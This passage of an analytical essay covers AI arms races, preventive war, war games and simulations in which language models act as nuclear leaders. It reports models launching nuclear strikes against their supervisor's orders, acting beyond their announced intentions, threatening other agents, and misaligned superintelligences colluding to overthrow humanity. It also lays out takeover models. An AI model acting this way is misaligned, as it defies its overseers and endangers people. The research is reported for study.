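| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |

The last row includes the worst outcomes, though not every case in it would be a war, since the United States might continue in better-protected data centres. If the numbers are roughly right, China's attacks would leave two nuclear powers in an unresolved conflict in two out of five cases where they worked. But the numbers are one analyst's guesses, and lowering each of the three chances by ten points would cut the 25% to 15%. Delaney thinks Russia might have even more reason than China to attack, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

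Burdette and Demelash study the same choice for RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking what usually tempts a state into preventive war. They find that the temptation depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI, and is greatest if leaders expect it to quickly give whoever gets it first enormous economic and military advantages. The newsletter Import AI pointed out that government advisers who convince leaders that powerful AI will change everything may also give them a reason to attack.

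*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether a faster race raises or lowers the risk of conflict. Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks that racing itself makes companies and governments careless, and that a state that feared for its nuclear deterrent would feel pressure to strike first. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but governments that believe AGI will decide their future have strong reasons to hide their progress.

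### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the weaker side

A state that has fallen behind in AI has much less reason to attack if its nuclear weapons will still keep it safe. James Fearon, whose theory of war as a failed bargain explains the commitment problem, argues in a chapter of the same collection that they will. To escape retaliation, an attacker with AGI would have to destroy all its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one the opponent launched.

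Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment. Thousands of machines would have to work perfectly in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and each has an independent 99% chance of being destroyed. The chance of destroying all 300 is about 5%, and on average three would survive. At 99.9% per warhead, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one survived. The failures might not be independent, since a single hack of the command system could disable many weapons together. Fearon answers that states can isolate their command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and that a hack would probably work only temporarily.

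A perfect defence looks harder still. The weaker state could add decoys, use missiles that change course at random, or deliver its bombs without missiles. Intelligence also has limits. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose where to attack, no AI can know the target before the order goes out.

If Fearon is right, even an enormous economic lead wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of destruction. A government fighting for its survival would probably accept more risk than one that only wanted to dominate it, which makes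 a decisive strategic advantage harder to achieve.

Fearon partly concedes that the argument has limits. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or officers, though he considers this fanciful. He also questions whether anyone can usefully discuss a superintelligence that nobody can imagine. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine, and compare people who speculate about how an ASI might disarm them to gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A nuclear deterrent also doesn't protect everything a state might value. China could keep its territory and its government while the United States grew a hundred times richer and claimed the resources of space. If most of the future's value lies in space, a rival that was perfectly safe at home could still lose nearly all of that value.

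Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a government might attack because it feared an AI-enabled first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Fearon's analysis would prevent a war only if governments on both sides knew it and found it convincing.

### Three cases from the nuclear age

**The American monopoly, 1945–49.** The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless the Soviets accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman did not attack. In June 1946 his representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work and that no great power be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but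 the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order required one side to rely on the other's promise, and the plan failed.

The case shows that a country with a great military advantage may decline to use it. But it is weak evidence about ASI, because the bombs might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. It is better evidence that intelligence services can misjudge a rival's progress. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and a CIA estimate written three weeks later still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. An intelligence service that can be wrong by four years about a programme that needed mines, reactors and a test site could easily misjudge one that consists largely of software.

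**China, 1963–64.** President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb so much that in 1963 he had envoy Averell Harriman sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping it, perhaps by force. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage, but in September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. This is the most useful precedent for a superpower considering a peacetime strike on another large country. The United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so a government should be still more reluctant to attack a rival that does. But some American officials had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much, and a government that expected ASI to end its independence would not conclude the same about ASI.

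In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq was at war with Iran, had no nuclear weapons and could do little to retaliate. The raid shows that states sometimes attack a technology they fear, and that such a strike can stay limited. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein's government into a secret and more determined weapons programme, which lasted until the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. An AI project would be harder to destroy than a single reactor, since its owners could keep copies of the model elsewhere.

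The two programmes whose owners were too risky to attack went ahead, and the country that was struck could not hit back. American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme follow the same pattern. These cases suggest that a missile strike between the United States and China is unlikely, but they are of little use for predicting secret sabotage, which is less risky and easier to deny.

### The case for staying ahead

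Some writers think one democracy, or a coalition of them, should win the race to advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would give the United States time to slow down at the critical moment and make the AI safe. It could then offer other countries a safety agreement from a position of strength. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, use it to defend themselves, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up competing. He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

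This case deserves weight because a longer lead gives a developer more time for extra safety work. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival can spend at most three months on that work before it loses the lead, compared with two years for one that is two years ahead. Who wins also matters if an authoritarian government would probably rule the world worse than an elected one. Wildeford and Delaney add that accepting MAIM would freeze the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

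Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race that count against this plan. The country that starts the race could lose it. The race could also cause a war by encouraging governments to automate nuclear decisions and making each side fear that the other was pulling ahead. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system for automating nuclear launch decisions, and a weaker state today might be tempted to do the same. The race would also worsen tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The third risk is that rivals might rush so much that people lose control of AI. Officials who think defeat is unbearable could accept a chance of catastrophe above 10%, just as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be "dead than Red".

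They also question Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would not attack before the United States had superintelligence, and that China would then give in or the United States could disarm it with acceptable losses. The plan also assumes that the American government would use its lead to work on safety. Otherwise the lead gives no extra protection, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

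*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to ASI also imply that the race is dangerous. Racing makes sense if ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But China's government would then understand it too, and would have good reason to attack or to cut corners on safety to get there first. Inside the winning country, whoever controlled the ASI would have the same overwhelming advantage over courts, legislators and voters. Assuming that ASI is less powerful avoids these dangers but also removes the reason to race. Fearon similarly argues that if AI could do anything, no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

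The argument works well against an open race between two well-informed rivals. It is less effective against someone who hopes the rival won't notice, or who thinks the rival will race regardless. In the second case, stopping alone could give the rival the decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman respond that both states would prefer a joint halt if each could trust the other to keep it, so the dispute depends on whether they could verify one. Their argument gives both governments a strong reason to seek such an agreement, but no guidance on what to do if the other refuses.

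### Whether China is racing

Much of the case for the United States racing to build AGI rests on the belief that China is already racing. The most recent detailed assessment, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost.

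Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical about the race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the early nuclear age, and they note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from it. Chinese companies are competing hard, and their best models are only months behind the leaders. That is evidence of ability more than of a government plan to dominate the world, but it also means China could join a race quickly if its leaders decided one had begun.

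The American and Chinese governments have reached limited agreement on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and according to CNAS they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could eventually let each side explain what it would regard as a threat, but it falls far short of the inspections and shared red lines that a stable form of MAIM would need. CNAS wants the talks to cover AGI. It also advises the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

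## Crises played out by people and by language models

Researchers already run exercises like the one CNAS proposes, some with people playing governments and companies and some with language models. These games can show which moves players tend to choose and whether changing a rule makes them less likely to escalate. The games can't show how often real crises would end in war, because the players' choices depend on invented rules.

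### People playing governments and companies

In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They choose what to research and which policies to adopt, and a facilitator decides what follows. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They describe races that destabilised the game's world, and international agreements that players repeatedly reached and then struggled to keep, which fits the commitment problem. Because these are facilitators' impressions and not counts of wars and treaties, they don't give a probability of either.

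TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, who included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team's choice is evidence that people under pressure choose such a ban, but the higher odds of invasion reflect only the moderator's beliefs about Taiwan.

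Gruetzemacher told Axios that one of the biggest variables is who holds power in the United States (*Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). A full game takes four to five hours, and people who play online tend to lose interest, so researchers can't easily replay one crisis hundreds of times with a single rule changed.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing it. In one of its games, an unreleased AI with nearly half of the world's computing power was far ahead of all others for a time. In another phase, the public had access to frontier AI, but this made little difference to the outcome. One participant thought the China team had been too timid and wanted to see whether it could win by pressing for a deal early. Bargaining theory supports that idea, since a state that is about to fall behind has the most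 bargaining power before it does. Another version starts with an unusually competent American president who is worried about AI and leads an international agreement to pause. If that game ended peacefully, the choice of president would be a large part of the reason.

RAND's exercises are shorter and have only one side. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people per session. In the sessions that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players act as the American president's senior security advisers and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Together they diagnose a crisis and recommend a response. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that players wanted faster analysis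 of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. Without an opposing team, these sessions can't show whether rivals would reach a deal. They do suggest that officials would enter a crisis unsure of what was happening, and critics of mutual sabotage expect false alarms under that kind of uncertainty.

League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that all such games push players towards action much more strongly than reality does. People who have set aside an afternoon to play out a crisis are unlikely to spend it waiting, though real governments often wait.

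### Language models as nuclear leaders

Language models can play far more games than people can. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run simulated countries that could sign trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally took violent or even nuclear actions. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, and in some of its simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

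The most detailed experiment is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached or passed each level of escalation.

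| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Threats seldom worked. The opponent backed down only 25% of the time after a move at the nuclear level, and only 18% of the time after actual nuclear use.

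Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. On Payne's scale, tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's highest move in a game was typically 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with a deadline. Opponents that had come to predict restraint from it were badly wrong. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with different stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

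The software also created accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and it told only the side that had made the original move. This happened at least once in 86% of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, while Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The opponent saw an attack and couldn't know it was an accident, so each side held private information that it couldn't credibly share.

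In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models' reasoning favored acting before the balance shifted, which closely matches the theory of preventive war. But the instructions included the words "this opportunity may not come again", so the reasoning may only have repeated that premise.

In roughly 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming". The scoring explains at least part of it. The side that escalated further took territory from the other in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a big enough lead won the game. War wore down both armies, but the game did not count deaths. Because the two sides had so little to lose by fighting, they had almost no bargaining range in Fearon's sense. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model would turn down a bargain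 that benefited its own side.

### Whether the escalation comes from the models or the game

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players into a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players found ways to avoid escalating, which the analysts had not expected. They did so again after one country, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. The nuclear attacks began only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version had just a few runs. Unlike Payne's players, these at first chose their own goals, and they could write any move instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs of a single model to find out.

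Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data, which contain much more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. Both explanations could be true. An ambitious goal may be enough to make a model apply the Cold War strategy it was trained on. This matters for AI that obeys its controller, because a president who orders an AI adviser to win a dispute is giving it such a goal.

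Language models recommend nuclear threats or nuclear use less often in answer to a single question than over a whole game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model. Every one of Payne's games included nuclear signalling, but those games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 8% chance of a nuclear threat or worse, about 92% of games would include at least one. A model that looks fairly cautious when asked once could therefore still be a dangerous adviser in a long crisis.

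Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three models chose them more often when the prompt mentioned both a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight of its models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one game, a model playing the United States escalated as far as the scale allowed while telling few detectable lies, and it justified its moves in legal language.

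Models may also behave differently because they take the crisis for a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic board game. The game's rules made launching the best move every time, so choosing to strike is as much evidence that a model can follow the rules as that it is aggressive. Even so, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, which suggests that their choices don't reflect a stable attitude to nuclear war.

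Language models also seem to be poor stand-ins for human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. They also played much the same way whether they were told to simulate pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and the advisers they simulated all agreed with one another. Newer models may do better, but a model that plays pacifists and sociopaths alike is no use for predicting what a particular president would do. League and Dawson add that more runs don't remove a bias, just as weighing meat a thousand times doesn't correct for the butcher's thumb on the scale.

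### More players, a known ending and the chance to talk

Very simple games are less realistic, but they make it much easier to see what changed the result. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), models chose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for a model was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, worst of all, being attacked while doing nothing. Each of four models played 20 games of every version, for 320 games in all.

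| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| The same with three players | 81.3% |
| The same with two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| The same with two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

Fearon's two gunslingers have the same preferences, and in theory they have little reason to trust each other. When language models played the basic game, about a third of the games stayed peaceful for all ten rounds, which is more than the theory predicts.

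Chupilkin links the higher figure for three players to greater fear of being attacked, and that fear appears in the models' written reasoning. Some of the rise also comes from simply having one more player who might attack. If two equally aggressive players, acting independently, produce an attack in 65% of games, adding a third player like them would raise that to 79%. This effect must be smaller in the actual games, because the four models differed greatly in how readily they attacked. Herd is pessimistic about a world with many owners of AGI because of the same arithmetic.

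Making the last round known was the most dangerous change. Nobody has a reason to hold back in round ten, the last round, so a careful player expects an attack then and prefers to strike in round nine. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. The models attacked in every game, but after 1.7 peaceful rounds on average, so they followed this logic only roughly. Two governments would be in a similar position if they came to expect that one of them would have an ASI by a certain year.

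Messages reduced attacks even though nothing forced the players to keep their word. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, since a player who plans to attack has good reason to promise peace. Most of the remaining attacks were one-sided, so some players suffered for holding back. Payne's models could also announce their intentions, but this did little good. Claude kept its word on minor moves, but on more serious ones its actions went beyond its announcements 60% to 70% of the time, and its opponents never adjusted. Communication seems to calm rivals who are mostly honest, but a dishonest rival can exploit it.

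*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) applies the method to an AI race between two to five companies, each of which can proceed slowly and safely or go faster and risk losing its final reward. The mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that more competitors usually mean less safety. In the 2026 study, the effect of adding competitors depended on which language model was playing. The study also tested whether the players understood the game. Some could recite the rules but tracked the state of play or calculated expected payoffs poorly, so a reckless move by one of them might be a miscalculation. Few of the crisis simulations check for this, although a model that misjudges a simple race could easily misjudge a nuclear crisis too.

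### Agents that bargain for different people

Companies already want AI agents to negotiate for their owners, so researchers can study threats and deals in ordinary settings, where the models are less likely to be play-acting. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), two agents acting for different people arrange an appointment. In one version, one agent cannot give up its owner's preferred time. It can, however, put a critical review on the permanent record of the other agent's owner, or report the other agent for misconduct, which might get that agent suspended.

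When the two agents reached a deal in this version, it was nearly always on the threatening agent's terms. But 44.7% of the negotiations ended without a deal, and 83% did when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the threatened agent. The researchers had mistakenly limited these negotiations to eight turns instead of the twelve they allowed elsewhere, and every failure came at that limit, so more time might have led more agents to give in. The threatening agent's refusal to compromise resembles that of the state that irreversibly tells its AI to demand $60 of the $100. That tactic works if the other side knows the demand is final, but the threatened agent's instructions did not include this information.

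One proposed defence accepts that threats will occur and tries to make them harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests it on 101 invented threats. An owner gives an agent an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about, such as preventing a stranger from burning the stranger's own money. Someone who wants to pressure the agent can then threaten to burn money instead of threatening to hurt the owner. If bargaining fails and the threat is carried out, the owner is unharmed. The agent must react to the substitute threat exactly as it would to the real one. If it gives in less readily, the threatener will go back to threatening the owner, and if it gives in more readily, the owner will lose more to extortion than before.

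Contracts deal with broken promises more directly. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents that each pursue their own owner's interests negotiate a contract and then carry it out. The agents did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions. Any treaty between a country about to build an ASI and a rival falling behind would be similarly unequal, so those agents would have struggled to write it.

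## The case for several controllers, and arrangements between one and many

Treaties are easier to write between equals, which is one reason to want several controllers of advanced AI. Another is that states lose their main reason to attack a rival early if no rival is about to become unbeatable. A single controller would also be a single point of failure. In *My response to AI 2027*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2025) criticises the belief that the only safe plan is to help one well-behaved AI win the race. If the winner later turned on everyone else, nobody could resist it. Buterin was thinking of an AI with bad goals of its own, but people would be just as helpless against an obedient AI with a bad owner.

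Spreading power can also limit abuse. In the debate about a single ruler, Herd's opponent cousin_it gives the example of India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and stopped after independence. But independence also gave Indians a government that had to answer to them, so the example supports accountability more than having many rulers. Ten dictators with an ASI each would be no more accountable than one, unless their subjects could leave one for another.

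Dividing power among several holders also makes moral error less dangerous, since one of them may get right what the others get wrong. Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders for this purpose is between about 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The estimate leaves out fairness and the kind of people who seize power, both of which would probably favour spreading power more widely. The advantage shrinks if more than a tenth of powerholders want to use distant space for purposes that conflict with the best ones. By this measure, a world divided between two or five heads of state is hardly better than one with a single head of state. A single project in which millions of voters had a real say could do much better.

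### When one AI defeats the rest

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that every new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. They think having many survivors is safer, because a friendly minority can still protect people or join a coalition, as small states do. They concede that people might die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, so the advantage depends on such wars being rare.

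The same reasoning applies to obedient AI, with good and bad controllers in place of good and bad AIs. Suppose there are 20 controllers, and each has an independent 10% chance of being good. The chance that at least one is good is 88%. But if each also has an independent 10% chance of being terrible, the chance that at least one is terrible is 88% too. Having many controllers helps if a few good ones can protect people from the rest, and it hurts if a few terrible ones can destroy everyone. Whether it is better to have many controllers therefore depends on whether attack or defence is easier.

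The chances may not be independent either. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), one reader pointed out that AI companies use similar methods and data, so their AIs could share the same flaws. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Human controllers could make a similar bargain. Five rulers might agree never to fight each other or interfere with how the others treat their subjects.

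Most of *The Polarity Problem* is a model of whether one AGI or several will survive. The first AGI prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, which meanwhile prepares a defence. If *A* is the time needed to prepare the attack, *D* the time needed for the defence and *L* the second AGI's lag behind the first, the first AGI wins when:

*A* < *L* + *D*

Suppose the attack takes 30 days, the defence takes three, and the second AGI is 15 days behind. It finishes its defence on day 18 and both survive. If it were 28 days behind, it would finish on day 31, one day too late. How fast the AGIs become powerful doesn't matter in this model, as long as the speed is the same for both, because slower growth delays the attack and the defence equally.

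In one of the paper's examples, someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days should put the chance of a single survivor at 92% or more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that the lag will be longer than the attack time, and also that defence will take longer than attack. Either condition would be enough for the first AGI to win. They would like several AGIs to survive, but by their own estimates a single survivor is more likely.

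They then let each AGI decide whether attacking is worth the risk. In an invented example, victory is worth 1 and peace 0.6. If rivals do little in return, so that a failed attack is still worth 0.5, an AGI will attack whenever its chance of success is above 20%. If rivals punish failure so severely that it is worth 0, the chance has to be above 60%. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself. Each additional rival is also another that an attacker must disable in time.

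Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making a failed attack worse for the attacker and keeping AGIs uncertain about one another's capabilities. Fearon's theory suggests reducing that uncertainty, because hidden strength makes it harder to agree on a deal. They differ from Fearon because their model assumes that AGIs can't make deals. Starting more AGI projects would shorten the lag between them, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that it would make people safer overall, because a universal agreement not to build AGI would also become harder to reach.

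One AI researcher gives several reasons to expect many AIs. One is that training a successor takes three to six months, so a developer three months ahead can complete at most one round of improvement before others reach the same point. The researcher also expects diminishing returns, because each gain has required far more computing power than the last. Recent evidence weakens the argument about diminishing returns. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting unseen text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

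The researcher's other argument comes from strategy games about building empires. Against computer opponents, the largest empire usually keeps growing until nobody can stop it. Human opponents anticipate this and ally against the leader. An AI that could beat any single rival might likewise lose to several together, if they had time to unite. But disloyal officials and slow messages also limited the size of real empires, and a state run by AI might have neither problem.

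### If everyone has AI that can invent weapons

Herd's main objection to wide access is that an AGI's owner can gain more power by telling it to improve itself or invent something new. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) compares an AGI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. If millions of people had one, defenders would have to stop every weapon that any of them devised. Herd's examples include viruses designed to target particular people, tiny assassination drones and asteroids steered towards the Earth.

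The alternative is to prevent people from building such weapons, which requires surveillance. Factories and computers will probably become smaller, and their owners could hide them underground, under the sea or in space. Surveillance would then have to expand into a panopticon, a system that could observe anyone at any time. Whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent. Giving the strongest AI to a few guardians and weaker AI to everyone else would not help, because the guardians could use theirs to attack.

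Herd limits this objection to future AI. He thinks today's downloadable models probably make the world safer, and he would like power to be widely shared up to the point where that threatens humanity's survival. As a possible solution, he suggests that many parties run the surveillance together, though he has no design for such a system. Encryption would protect the data, and AIs that anyone could inspect would answer questions about security without revealing anything else.

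cousin_it replies that threatening the whole world is a moving target, because everyone else's technology improves too. If someone made a virus in a basement, another person's AI could design a cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and an intelligence agency's AI could block a cyberattack. Larger weapons would be easier to detect. He therefore expects world takeover to remain out of reach for small owners, who would use their AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to the powerful. He admits that somebody might invent a device that nobody could defend against, but he considers the danger from all-powerful rulers much more certain.

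His reply depends on defences arriving in time. A cure that an AI designs in two days will save few people if the virus has already spread unnoticed for two months. Defenders also have to succeed repeatedly, because under wide access each new weapon would start another race between attack and defence. As with Tyre's many fronts, even a small chance of losing each race would add up. The model in *The Polarity Problem* leaves this out by assuming that a completed defence blocks every later attack.

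### Buterin's programme of defence

Buterin wants to improve those odds by building defences early, without putting one authority in charge of everyone's safety. He calls this approach d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration, and summarises it as armouring the sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, his 2023 essay on the subject recommended work on cybersecurity, biosecurity, resilient infrastructure and reliable information.

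Buterin's most detailed example is an engineered disease. He estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne infections by a factor of four. Sensors that told people within hours that they were infected could cut it by another factor of three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a reduction this large would bring that number to one or less, and the disease would stop spreading. But he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and at the low end measles would still spread. The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone adopts all three measures.

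He is equally optimistic about software. He expects that if everyone has AI that can find flaws, developers will use it to remove them before releasing a program. He would protect people from extremely persuasive AI by giving them AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. These defenses don't have to make an attack impossible, because a powerful state or AI might decide not to attack if it expected even partial failure.

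Buterin acknowledges that the programme can work only if local authorities run their own physical security, attackers cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them, and people still want to defend themselves. He therefore worries about a single actor getting far ahead, and he considers blanket opposition to downloadable models risky. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes a related idea, which is to weaken dominant companies by letting outsiders build products that work with theirs without their permission.

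Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, agrees with much of this but doubts that defences can replace policing. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it isn't feasible to make everyone impossible to kill. He also fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, since the stronger AI could think of an attack they had missed or sabotage their preparations. Tom Davidson answered that a six-month lag seems tolerable, because an attacker would need years to build the factories and machines for a takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that people rarely build defences in advance. He noted that chatbots had already contributed to psychosis in some users, and that nobody had built an AI to talk those users out of it.

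### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity, and it suggests that both sides of the debate could be right at different times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that when attacker and defender both invest a little, the attacker tends to benefit, but when both invest heavily, the defender may benefit. For example, if a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender independently find the same share of them, the attacker can use only the flaws it has found that the defender has missed.

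| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

Better AI makes the program less safe at first and then much safer. The table assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds, but VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's ledger suggests that repair is now the slow step. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), attackers still exploit about 1.4% of known flaws. Since the number of known flaws has more than doubled, the number they exploit has probably doubled too.

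CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So effective defences existed, but many organisations hadn't adopted them, which supports Yudkowsky's point about human behaviour more than Herd's claim about technology.

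Researchers could test the dispute more directly by giving attackers the newest model and defenders one that was three, six or twelve months older. The lag at which the defenders began to lose would show whether Kokotajlo or Davidson was closer to the truth. In biology, useful measurements would include how much filters and ultraviolet light reduce infections in ordinary buildings, and how many people catch a new disease before anyone detects it. Success in one field is weak evidence of success in another, because a software update can reach a billion computers in a day while improving the air in a billion rooms would take years.

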